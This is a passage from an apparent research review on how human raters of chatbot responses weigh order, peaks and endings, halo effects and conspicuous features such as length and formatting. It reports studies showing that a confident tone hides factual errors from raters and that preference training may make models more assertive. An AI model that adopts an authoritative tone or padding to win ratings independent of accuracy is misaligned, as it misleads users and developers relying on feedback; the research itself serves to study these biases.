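Several experiments support these predictions. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, found no reliable order effect when auditors' evidence was all positive or all negative. With mixed evidence, auditors who gave an opinion after each item showed recency in both experiments, but those who gave one opinion at the end showed it in only one. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when evidence conflicted, and a stronger effect when the items differed more in value. The effect persisted after training meant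 partly to help participants understand the task.

People don't always weigh evidence for and against. Sometimes they estimate a quantity, such as how good something is on a scale. In that case R is the current opinion, and the formula becomes a running average:

S_k = (1 − w_k) · S_{k−1} + w_k · s(x_k)

If w_k stays fixed at one half, the latest item always provides half of the current opinion, the item before it a quarter, and so on, which produces a recency effect. If w_k is one divided by the number of items seen so far, the opinion is an ordinary average and order doesn't matter.

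A rater normally gives one verdict after reading everything, and Hogarth and Einhorn treated this case separately. People who judge only at the end can combine all the evidence first and then adjust their initial opinion once:

S_k = S₀ + w_k [s(x₁, …, x_k) − R]

With simple items, they tend to use the first one as the starting point and let the rest adjust it, which produces primacy. With complex items, they can't hold everything in mind, so they update as they go even though nobody has asked for a running opinion. The model therefore makes these predictions for a short series of mixed evidence:

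| Type of item | Judging after each item | Judging once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as single words | Recency | Primacy |
| Complex, such as unfamiliar passages of text | Recency | Recency |

In a series of more than about 17 items, the model predicts a shift towards primacy (more weight on early items) as people tire and their opinions become harder to change.

Asch's lists fall under the top right of the table. The paragraphs of a chatbot response seem closer to the bottom right, so a rater who reads all of a fairly short response will probably give extra weight to its later parts. If the response is long or the rater is inattentive, the weight would shift back towards the earlier parts. The model was not built for rating text, and it is unclear whether a paragraph, a sentence or a claim should count as one item.

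### Peaks and endings

In the belief-adjustment model, a passage's weight depends on its position, but a passage can also count for more because it is extreme. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last moment. If raters judged responses this way, the most extreme passage and the last one would decide most labels, and changes to the others would have almost no effect.

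*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an early test with written numbers. Participants saw series of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly reported every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it added five more minutes of discomfort. The average of the peak and the end is 8 for the shorter series and 6 for the longer one. Across all the series, the peak and end accounted for 94% of the variance in people's judgements, and duration explained only another 3%.

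Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would choose more pain over less for themselves. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 while the water slowly warmed to about 15°C, which most still found unpleasant. After each trial, the students spent seven minutes on a personality questionnaire. Once they had done both trials, they chose which one to repeat.

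Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the longer trial. The choice depended on whether the ending had felt milder. The longer trial was chosen by 17 of the 21 students whose reported discomfort had dropped by at least two points on a 15-level meter, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the meter, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, so continuous reporting of discomfort had not caused the effect.

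Most students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge when they chose. Kahneman and colleagues call this duration neglect and attribute it to attention rather than a failure of memory. They add that duration probably counts when an experience is much longer or shorter than people expect, and they suspect that opening moments dominate some memories.

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, found a similar pattern in hospitals. They recorded the pain of 154 patients during a colonoscopy and 133 during lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones. The patients' later judgements of total pain correlated strongly with the worst pain and with the pain in the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as particularly bad.

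An easier procedure might also tend to end more gently, so those correlations don't show that a milder ending improves the memory. *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) tested this with 682 patients. For a random half, doctors left the tip of the instrument in place for a short time at the end, when it caused less pain. These patients remembered the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, which is good evidence that endings affect memories of pain.

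The ending may shape an overall judgement only if people perceive it as the end. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) describes an earlier experiment in which strangers talked for several sessions. People's feelings during the final conversation closely matched their view of the whole relationship if they believed the acquaintance was over, but didn't match it at all if they expected to meet again. The last paragraph of a response is clearly an ending, but a user in the middle of a longer conversation may expect the discussion to continue.

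### Whether a plain average predicts as well

The peak-end rule predicts people's judgements well, but so does the average of the whole experience. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from earlier research. The peak and end correlated 0.58 with people's overall evaluations, explaining about a third of the variance. Duration had essentially no effect. The peak-end effect was stronger than that of the beginning or the least intense moment, and similar to that of the plain average.

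Fredrickson and Kahneman's own data show why it is hard to choose between the two. They had 32 students watch short, plotless film clips, such as penguins diving or an amputation, and report their feelings throughout. Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long. Overall ratings correlated between 0.66 and 0.77 with the peak and with the end, but only 0.13 with duration for pleasant clips and 0.25 for unpleasant ones. Once they accounted for the peak and end, duration made almost no difference to the ratings.

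The researchers also calculated the average feeling, but it added no new information, so they used the peak and end as the more efficient measures. These measures were bound to be similar because the content within each clip barely changed. For unpleasant clips, the peak and end correlated at 0.91, and the end added almost nothing to the peak in predicting the overall rating.

The predictions of the averaging and peak-end rules inevitably overlap somewhat, even in material that varies a lot, because the peak and the end are both part of the average. If responses had four paragraphs with independent, normally distributed scores, the plain average would still correlate at about 0.71 with the average of the best and last paragraphs. A study therefore needs experiences for which the rules make clearly different predictions, and many of the classic examples don't provide them. For example, the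 average discomfort is 5 in the sequence 2-5-8 and 4.75 in 2-5-8-4, so an averaging rule also correctly predicts that the second will be judged less unpleasant, though it predicts a much smaller difference than the peak-end rule.

Other researchers have questioned how general the peak-end rule is. Tully and Meyvis argued in 2016 that people do not inherently give endings too much weight. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule on well-being in daily life. The effects of peaks and ends depended on the wording of the question and the definitions of "peak" and "end".

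How the peak is defined can change which response the peak-end rule favours. Suppose a rater would score the four paragraphs of response A 7, 7, 7 and 7, and those of response B 5, 9, 4 and 8. The plain average favours A, by 7 to 6.5. If the peak is the best paragraph, the peak-end rule favours B, by (9 + 8)/2 = 8.5 to 7. But people judging pain treat the worst moment as the peak. If the peak here is the worst paragraph, the rule favours A, because B gets only (4 + 8)/2 = 6.

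The table adds two order-dependent rules and a version of B with its last two paragraphs swapped. A scores 7 under every rule.

| Rule | B (5, 9, 4, 8) | B with the last two swapped (5, 9, 8, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Early paragraphs count more (weights 4, 3, 2, 1) | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Running average, latest paragraph counts for half | 6.75 | 5.75 |
| Best paragraph and last paragraph | 8.5 | 6.5 |
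| Worst paragraph and last paragraph | 6 | 4 |

B wins only if raters are generous about the weak paragraphs and remember the best one. An ordinary recency effect is not enough, because the last paragraph would have to account for about 63% of the running average before B overtook A.

The rules also differ in which edits matter. Improving B's third paragraph from 4 to 6 would raise its plain average to 7, tying it with A. B's score based on the best and last paragraphs would stay at 8.5. Under that rule, changing the third paragraph doesn't affect the label unless it becomes better than the second.

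### How far this applies to reading a response

Most of these experiments asked people to judge something that was no longer in front of them. Raters can go back to the text, as those in PreferRead often did, so they don't have to rely on a few remembered moments as much as a patient looking back on a colonoscopy does.

Fredrickson and Kahneman's second film experiment suggests that this difference matters. In it, 96 students watched the same clips and then ranked them. Half knew about the ranking task beforehand and could evaluate each clip as they watched, while the other half ranked them from memory. For the unpleasant clips, length correlated with ranking at 0.24 among students who knew about the task and 0.12 among those who didn't, so duration neglect was stronger in judgements from memory. Preference raters are more like the students who knew, because they know from the start that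 they will have to choose.

The clearest sign that the peak-end rule doesn't fully apply to responses is the effect of length. Under duration neglect, a longer response should be rated no higher than a shorter one with the same best passage and ending, but raters often prefer longer responses. Some of that preference may be justified, since extra paragraphs, unlike extra minutes of pain, can contain information the user wanted.

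Text also has content that raters can check against the request. The last paragraph of a response can withdraw a claim or reveal that the earlier reasoning was wrong, whereas feeling worse in the last minute of a procedure doesn't change what happened in the first. A reader who gives such a paragraph extra weight isn't making the same mistake as the students who held their hands in cold water.

Recency experiments generally made sure that participants attended to every item. Raters often don't read a response in full, so its ending may affect their judgement less than those experiments suggest.

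### Later turns in a conversation

Two studies of chatbots provide more direct evidence about order, although neither covers paragraphs within a single response. One is about successive turns in a conversation, and the other is about which of two responses a rater sees first.

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), Smith, Hsu and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with one of four dialogue models from Facebook's BlenderBot research. Each conversation had six turns per speaker. After each bot message, the worker marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting. At the end, they rated the bot from 1 to 5 on similar qualities. The researchers then used the six sets of marks from about 270 conversations to predict the final ratings.

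The marks for later turns generally had larger coefficients, meaning they were more strongly associated with the final rating. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a possible recency bias. That fits the belief-adjustment model, which predicts recency effects when people give an opinion after every item. It also fits older findings that recency effects are stronger when people judge straight away, while the latest information is still fresh.

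There are other explanations. The conversations all began with "Hi!", and the first replies were mostly greetings and pleasantries, which reveal little about a bot's quality. In a separate comparison, workers chose between two models' replies at every turn, and the stronger model's advantage was usually smaller at the start. Some faults also can't appear early, because a bot can't repeat or contradict itself until it has said something. A sensible judge might therefore give later turns more weight. A worker's mark for the sixth turn might also partly reflect an opinion formed over the previous five.

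The same study shows that an overall verdict can differ a lot from the sum of verdicts on the parts. One comparison was between a model trained for dialogue and a version without that training. When workers chose between the two at each turn, the trained model won more turns in 93% of conversations, excluding the first turn. When other workers read two finished conversations and chose the speaker they would prefer to talk to, it won only 70% of the time. The researchers suggest that people notice senseless replies more during a conversation than when they read it afterwards. The two groups saw different conversations, so the gap can't be attributed solely to how people combine turns.

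### The first and second response

The order in which a rater sees the responses is separate from the order of passages within each response. A rater might prefer whichever response they saw last but weigh all its paragraphs equally, or have no such preference but give too much weight to the opening of every response.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, studied the effect of response order by showing people two responses in turn. They took 100 pairs from PRISM, a public collection of conversations in which users rated chatbot responses, and converted every response to speech. One group of raters read the responses and another listened to them. For each of 20 pairs, each person scored both responses on sliders from 1 to 100, with the numbers hidden, and then chose one response or a tie. The analysis included 94 people, which gave about nine ratings for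 each response in each format.

Raters gave the second response higher scores in both text and audio. The estimated effect was about 2.6 points and didn't differ significantly between the formats. It persisted even though readers could reread as much as they liked, and in 23% of the audio trials people replayed the first response after hearing the second. Being able to return to earlier material therefore doesn't always prevent order effects.

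An effect of 2.6 points is small compared with the score gaps behind most choices. Text raters scored the response they chose 42 points higher on average, and audio raters scored theirs 28 points higher. When raters declared a tie, the gap was only three or four points. Response order would therefore mainly decide pairs that are already close. The estimate is also imprecise. Broukhim and colleagues ran follow-up tests with five new groups on subsets of 30 prompts, and the second response came out ahead in four of the five groups.

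Memory may not be the cause of this effect, which the researchers call a recency bias. Someone scoring the first response has nothing to compare it with and may leave room at the top of the scale for something better. PreferRead, which showed both responses on screen together, found no overall preference for either side. The effect may therefore depend on showing responses one after the other, which is unavoidable for audio but unusual for text.

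Randomising the order of the responses, or their side of the screen, leaves noise in individual labels. The paper suggests that this noise explains why raters' choices of A, B or a tie agreed barely better than chance. A simpler explanation is that "A" meant whichever response a rater saw first, as the paper says elsewhere, so two raters who preferred the same text could record opposite answers.

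Length had a larger effect than order in this study. Longer responses scored higher in both formats, by about 4.9 points in text and 3.5 in audio for the same increase in length. Length may have helped less in audio because listeners can't see how long a response is before it starts, or skim it. The study did not add or remove text, so longer responses may have scored higher partly because they contained more useful information.

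People who heard the responses often preferred different ones from people who read them. The two groups' average scores favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Agreement was higher when both groups had clear preferences. Their preferences differed on 68% of prompts that made sense only in light of the previous message, compared with 35% of prompts that stood on their own. The words were identical in both formats, so a preference also depends on how people take in the text.

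Some of this disagreement reflects how unreliable individual ratings are. Broukhim and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 when ratings show nothing consistent about the responses and 1 when raters agree perfectly. For one rater it was 0.24 in text and 0.31 in audio. The reliability of an average over k raters follows from the value ρ for one:

Reliability of k raters = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

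With ρ = 0.24, four text raters reach a reliability of about 0.56, and nine reach about 0.74. Broukhim and colleagues therefore recommend three or four raters for moderate reliability and about nine for good reliability, though text fell slightly short of "good" even with nine. A single label for a close pair could easily have been different with another rater or another order.

Ratings from AI models helped to identify pairs where a single human rating was unreliable. GPT-4o and two other models scored the same responses as the human raters. One human rating matched the full group's choice for 76% to 78% of prompts when the AI scores for the two responses were far apart, but for only about half when the scores were close. Developers could therefore send close pairs to more raters, ideally varying the order of the responses between raters.

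### Moving one passage

None of this evidence directly shows how much a paragraph's position within a response matters. Smith and colleagues did not change the order of the turns, and Broukhim and colleagues changed the order of whole responses. A direct test would move one passage, leave everything else the same and collect new labels from people who had not seen either version.

Lists of independent tips would suit a test of order effects, because the tips can be reordered without making the text incoherent. Suppose one of the five tips in a response is wrong. Some raters see the wrong tip first and others see it last, and all of them compare the response with the same alternative. If raters read everything and update their opinion as they go, the belief-adjustment model predicts that the response will lose more votes when the wrong tip comes last. If many raters stop early, it should lose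 more when the wrong tip comes first. Recording how far each rater read would help separate the two effects, which could otherwise cancel out.

The experiment would need many raters if the effect is as modest as the one between responses. Researchers would need about 1,600 independent labels for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in vote share from 50% to 55%.

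## How one impression spreads to other judgements

The averaging and peak-end rules give each passage its own value, but a passage can also change what a reader thinks of the rest of the text. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which an overall impression, or one conspicuous trait, influences ratings of other traits. If raters of chatbot responses are prone to it, a confident opening could make them trust an unrelated figure three paragraphs later.

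### A warm instructor and a cold one

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, repeats some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.51 with those for physique and 0.64 with those for character. Eight judges' ratings of cadets' general ability as officers correlated at 0.67, on average, with their ratings of flying ability, a much more specialised skill.

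Thorndike's figures suggest a halo, but the more intelligent cadets may really have been better leaders. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, avoided this problem with an experiment that showed 118 students a seven-minute video interview with a psychology instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a marked accent. He was enthusiastic and respectful towards students in one version and cold in the other, saying, for instance, that he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Each student saw one version, then rated how much they would like the instructor as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

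Students' liking for him averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of those who saw the warm version found his accent irritating, compared with a large majority of those who saw the cold one.

To check whether the instructor had simply smiled more when he was being warm, Nisbett and Wilson showed both versions to 34 other students with the sound off. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. The silent videos couldn't show whether he had softened his accent in the warm role.

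Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weaker and a stronger form of the halo effect. In the weaker form, people guess at traits they know little about from the ones they know. For example, a rater who can't check a date might assume it is right because the response seems competent. In the stronger form, an overall impression changes people's judgement of something they have enough information to judge separately, such as a face on a screen. This happens when a rater overlooks an obvious arithmetic error because the response seems competent.

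Most students denied that their liking had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version thought his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, rather than the reverse. In a separate paper, the two psychologists argued more generally that people have little insight into how they reach judgements.

The effect also occurs when people rate things such as essays and brands. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 experiment by Landy and Sigall, in which male students gave an essay higher marks if they thought an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. Beckwith, Kassarjian and Lehmann, in *Halo Effects in Marketing Research*, review similar effects in consumers' ratings of brands. A very short description may be enough to create a halo. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, people who had heard a lecturer was warm thought him a more effective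 teacher than people who had heard he was cold did.

### Why correlated ratings prove little

When people rate chatbots on several qualities, the scores also go up and down together. In a pilot study for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow asked 514 people to rate conversations with chatbots on 30 qualities. The scores overlapped so much that the researchers could not separate "task effectiveness" from "reasoning and understanding", and they settled on four broad qualities. In *The State of HUMAINE*, a later report on the same project, Prolific reports that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in ratings and attributes that factor to a halo effect.

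Similar scores for two qualities can be accurate, since a model that reasons well may also write clearly. Psychologists call this true halo, and use the term illusory halo when a rater's impression of one quality spreads to another. *Ubiquitous Halo*, a 1981 review by Cooper, discusses the distinction.

Suppose a rater gives four responses these scores for clarity and accuracy. Cases 1 and 2 show two possibilities for the responses' true accuracy.

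| Response | Clarity score | Accuracy score | True accuracy, case 1 | True accuracy, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose a rater scores each response for clarity and accuracy, and the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. The rater may have judged accuracy without a mistake. Or true accuracy may have no correlation with the clarity scores, and the rater repeated each response's clarity score for accuracy. Nobody could tell which happened from the scores alone.

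Differences in taste can also produce correlations between judgements. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, a football player may like hearty, muscular men while a drama student prefers lean, witty ones. Each would give their preferred type high scores for both likeability and looks, even if neither judgement had influenced the other. Similarly, one rater may want short answers in plain words while another wants long answers in technical language.

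An obvious solution is to measure the true correlation separately and see whether the ratings exceed it. But random error in the ratings can hide a halo. Suppose each score is the sum of the true quality, the rater's overall impression and random error, all independent of one another. If the true qualities have a variance of 1 and correlate at ρ, impressions have a variance of H and errors a variance of E, then

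Observed correlation = (ρ + H) / (1 + H + E)

Three quite different situations give an observed correlation of 0.6:

- ρ = 0.6, with no halo and no error.
- ρ = 0.2 and H = 1, with no error. Most of the correlation is illusory.
- ρ = 0.8, H = 0.4 and E = 0.6. The observed correlation is lower than the true one, even though the halo has raised it from 0.5.

*An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* uses similar reasoning to explain why some studies had found "negative halo", where ratings correlate less with each other than the qualities being rated do. It reanalysed data from two earlier studies and concluded that a positive halo could have been present all along.

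In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), Murphy and Reynolds had people rate sets of videotapes in which the true correlations between qualities varied widely. The correlations in the ratings changed reliably only when the true ones were extremely different, and people overestimated the correlation only when the true correlation was small. In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), Murphy, Jako and Anhalt proposed a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research, because nobody had managed to separate the true part of halo from the illusory part.

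Measuring each rater's halo once and subtracting it from later ratings wouldn't work well either. *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) found that a rater's halo errors in two sets of ratings correlated at only about 0.2 if the behaviour they were rating had changed.

A more recent method estimates the overall quality of each piece of work, works out what scores a rater should then give it, and looks for correlations in the differences between the actual and expected scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied this method to 12 AI models grading 977 Brazilian essays on five skills. The models showed no credible excess of halo over trained human raters when both were compared on the same essays and scales, although an initial comparison had suggested that the models had at least as much. Asking a model for each score in a separate request roughly halved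 its halo, so producing the scores together must have caused part of it.

Some evidence also suggests that raters don't let one impression decide all their judgements. In the main study by Petrova and colleagues, people declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. If their overall preference had spread to every quality, they would have marked the winner as more trustworthy much more often.

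### Confident responses and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested for such effects by changing the responses. They asked four models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. Adding existing human-written texts brought the total to 900 responses.

One group of crowdworkers checked these responses for ten kinds of error: harmful content, poor grammar or spelling, going beyond what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring formatting instructions, irrelevance, factual mistakes, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction. A separate group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important.

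The researchers then fitted a regression to see how much each error lowered the overall score:

Predicted score = b − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Each e is 1 if the response contains that error and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the number of points the error subtracts. The method, called the lasso, penalises large weights, which sets the least useful ones to zero. Six of the ten errors kept a nonzero weight. Refusals had the largest weight, while factual mistakes and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones.

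The errors with no weight were also the rarest, and the lasso is less likely to give weight to rare errors. In its usual form, with Hosking and colleagues' penalty of 0.01, an error found in 1% of responses would have to lower the score by more than one point to get any weight. So the result doesn't show that raters would forgive harmful content. But the penalty can't explain the low weight for factual mistakes, because crowdworkers reported them more often than refusals.

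Raters may have noticed factual mistakes and not minded them much, or they may have missed them. Missing them seems likely to explain a good part of the result, because the people checking for errors had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the people scoring overall quality did not.

As attention checks, Hosking and colleagues included some responses that a model had written for a completely different request. Crowdworkers scored these lower than the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. They also marked these responses more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request. The researchers suspect that people formed a bad first impression and then expected to find other errors.

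Crowdworkers may have reported more factual mistakes simply because the response didn't match the request. An accurate description of a kettle can look false underneath a request about a toaster, even if the instructions say to ignore the request. The extra self-contradictions they reported are harder to explain this way. The bad impression didn't spread to every judgement, though, since crowdworkers did not report more repetition, refusals or formatting errors.

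The researchers' main experiment varied how assertive the responses were. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer cautiously and uncertainly, or authoritatively and persuasively. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. New groups of crowdworkers judged these responses and others written without special instructions, 1,500 in total. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of responses in which each group found factual mistakes, excluding refusals.

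| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer factual mistakes as the tone became more confident, while the researchers found more. Crowdworkers reported these mistakes at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious responses and 9% for authoritative ones. Reports of responses misrepresenting the request followed the same pattern. Complexity did not significantly affect how many factual mistakes crowdworkers reported.

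This is fairly good evidence that a confident tone hides errors, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers checked only about 60 responses of each kind, so 12.5% and 24.6% probably represent about 6 and 14 responses, a difference that could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing for. The instructions changed more than the tone, since cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. The model Command 52B, when told to be cautious and asked how to make sloe gin, explained how to make ordinary gin instead.

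Overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity. The influence could run in either direction, since people may call a response assertive because they think it is good.

The order of tasks mattered too. When people checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores were more closely related to those errors than the scores of people who hadn't looked for them.

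Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B came across as more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Meta had trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning on newly generated responses, while Cohere had only fine-tuned Command on preference scores. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. It is weak because the models differed in size and training data, and both had learned from human preferences in some form.

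### Related findings from 2026

These models are obsolete, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. Newer models, such as those in IFLLM, seldom make obvious errors, so it is harder to check their tone against their content, but there are also fewer errors that a confident tone could cause raters to miss.

Two studies suggest that people still let impressions formed outside a text affect how they judge it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels indicating whether a person or an AI had written a comment biased people's judgements of its logic more than they biased language models' judgements. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of AI models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. In both studies the impression came from information about the source, so neither shows that one passage can affect the judgement of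 another.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied how people judge a whole text when one part of it is wrong. They used four collections of AI-written summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source document. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. The researchers had five language models score each sentence, then compared the human labels with both the average and the lowest sentence score.

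If people had applied the strict rule, their labels should have matched the lowest score better than the average. In two of the four collections, the labels matched the average better with all five checking models. In the other two, they did so with three of the five. A model that occasionally flags a sentence by mistake would also make the average look like the better match, but the researchers checked 492 sentences by hand and judged the error rates too low to explain the result.

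They then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged a sentence as unsupported. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. The researchers checked a sample of 78 flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported.

A good overall impression could have made up for the bad sentences, though raters may also have missed them or thought them too minor to matter. Whatever the reason, the bad sentences didn't decide the label when they should have. This is evidence against the idea that one flawed passage usually decides a judgement, at least when the flaw takes effort to find.

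### What a halo means for individual passages

A halo can give one passage far more influence than its length would suggest. Suppose a rater averages the n paragraphs of a response, but their opinion of each later paragraph shifts a fraction h of the way towards their opinion of the opening. The effective weights are then

Opening: (1 + (n − 1)h) / n

Each later paragraph: (1 − h) / n

If a response has four paragraphs and h is 0.3 (an invented value), the opening has a weight of 0.475 and each later paragraph has a weight of 0.175. If all four paragraphs are worth 5 and someone improves the opening to 9, the overall judgement rises by 1.9 points, compared with 1 point without a halo. Almost half of the 1.9 comes from the unchanged paragraphs. An experiment that edited one passage at a time would find a large effect for the opening and small effects elsewhere, as the few-spans claim predicts.

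But if the impression comes from the tone of the whole text, a halo effect counts against the claim. Deleting one confident sentence from a response that is confident throughout would hardly change the impression. Hosking and colleagues' instructions affected the whole of each response, and Nisbett and Wilson's instructor was warm or cold in nearly every answer. Both experiments show that an impression can spread, but not that a short passage is enough to create one. The lecturer who was merely described to people as warm is a closer parallel, though the description wasn't part of what he said.

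Halo effects also limit what developers can learn by asking raters for separate scores. A low accuracy score may be due to a wrong number, or to a brusque opening that made the rater distrust the rest of the response.

### When tone is reasonable evidence

Raters who trust a confident response aren't necessarily making a mistake. Checking facts takes time, and people who know a subject often do write about it with more confidence. Suppose 80% of responses are correct, and that 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones sound confident. The chance that a confident response is correct is then

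0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 86%

The chance for a hesitant response is only 50%. A rater with no time to check would be right to prefer the confident one.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that the confidence models reported when asked was biased but strongly related to their accuracy. This doesn't show whether their tone is equally informative. Other qualities that tend to go together can also be evidence of each other. In *Is Halo Helpful?*, Goffin, Jelley and Wagner (2003) tested whether halos sometimes make ratings more accurate, which could happen when a rater's overall impression is more reliable than their view of one quality.

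The argument fails if tone no longer depends on what the model knows. A developer can make a model sound authoritative with a single hidden instruction. Hosking and colleagues did this, and their authoritative responses seem to have contained more mistakes than their cautious ones. Training can gradually have the same effect. If raters reward confidence until 95% of correct responses and 95% of incorrect ones sound confident, a confident response in the example has an 80% chance of being correct, the same as any other response. A rater who still relied on the old pattern would estimate 86%.

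Relying on tone also makes little sense when a mistake is easy to see or would cause harm if missed. A rater comparing two medical answers that give different doses has good reason to spend a few minutes checking which is right.

Tone is a poor basis for a preference label, even when it is a good guide for a reader. The reward model receives the same text as the rater, so it can detect the tone without the rater's help. Developers pay raters partly to find out what the wording alone doesn't reveal, such as whether a stated dose is correct. A rater who judges the dose by the tone gives developers no new information about it.

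## Which conspicuous features predict the choice

Raters can see that one response has a table or is twice the length of the other well before they know whether either is correct. Several teams have analyzed large collections of votes to find which visible differences go with winning. Length and formatting predict the choice in many of these collections, and a refusal counts heavily against a response. But in one of the largest recent data sets, usefulness predicts the winner better than flattery does, and length doesn't help at all.

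All of these studies measure predictive value. None of them changed a response and collected new votes.

### Standing out by comparison

Salient information stands out from its surroundings and so draws attention. In a 1978 review, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske argued that people often give such information too much weight, without much thought. In one of their earlier experiments, observers sat around two people having a conversation. Observers who faced one speaker thought that speaker had influenced the conversation more, although everyone had heard the same words.

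The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer turned this idea into a formal theory of choice in papers from 2012 and 2013. They proposed that people give extra weight to the attribute that differs most between the options in percentage terms. Suppose a shop sells two wines for $10 and $20, and a customer thinks the more expensive one is 50% better. It costs 100% more, so the customer focuses on price and leans towards the cheaper bottle. A restaurant sells the same wines for $50 and $60. The more expensive wine now costs only 20% more, so its quality stands out and it becomes more attractive.

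A simple measure of how much a difference between a and b stands out is

Salience = |a − b| / (a + b)

Suppose a rater, after careful thought, would give response A 80 points for accuracy and 12 for presentation, and response B 70 and 20. A is better, by 92 points to 90. The salience of the difference in accuracy is 10/150, or 0.07, while for presentation it is 8/32, or 0.25. If the rater therefore counts accuracy at only 70% of its value, B wins, because A gets 0.7 × 80 + 12 = 68 points and B gets 0.7 × 70 + 20 = 69.

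On this theory, a feature's influence depends on the other response. Bold headings stand out against plain text but would hardly matter if the other response had them too. The rater also has to notice the difference, so a wrong date has no salience if nobody spots it. The economists were writing about prices and products, and the vote studies below were not designed to test their theory.

### Arena's style control

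In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, tried to separate the effect of presentation from the rest of a model's score. Its *Does style matter?* describes the method, called style control.

It starts from Arena's ordinary ranking, a Bradley-Terry regression that finds the strength β of each model that best fits all the votes. LMSYS then counted four things in every response: tokens, headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For each of them, it calculated the difference between the responses on the left and right of the screen as a share of their total:

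z = (left − right) / (left + right)

Apart from the sign, this is the salience formula above, although LMSYS chose it for a practical reason. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens look about equally long (z = −0.02), whereas responses of 20 and 40 tokens look very different (z = −0.33). After putting the four differences on a common scale, LMSYS added them to the regression:

P(left wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

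Each γ measures how strongly a difference in style is associated with winning when the models are equally strong. Each β now estimates how well a model would do if both responses had the same style. LMSYS fitted the regression separately with all four features, with formatting alone, and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
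| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a response one unit longer than its rival would win 56% of the time if the two models were equally strong. That advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's Elo scale, more than the 24 points between the first and seventh models in November 2026. When the regression includes length, one unit of any kind of formatting changes the chance of winning by less than a percentage point.

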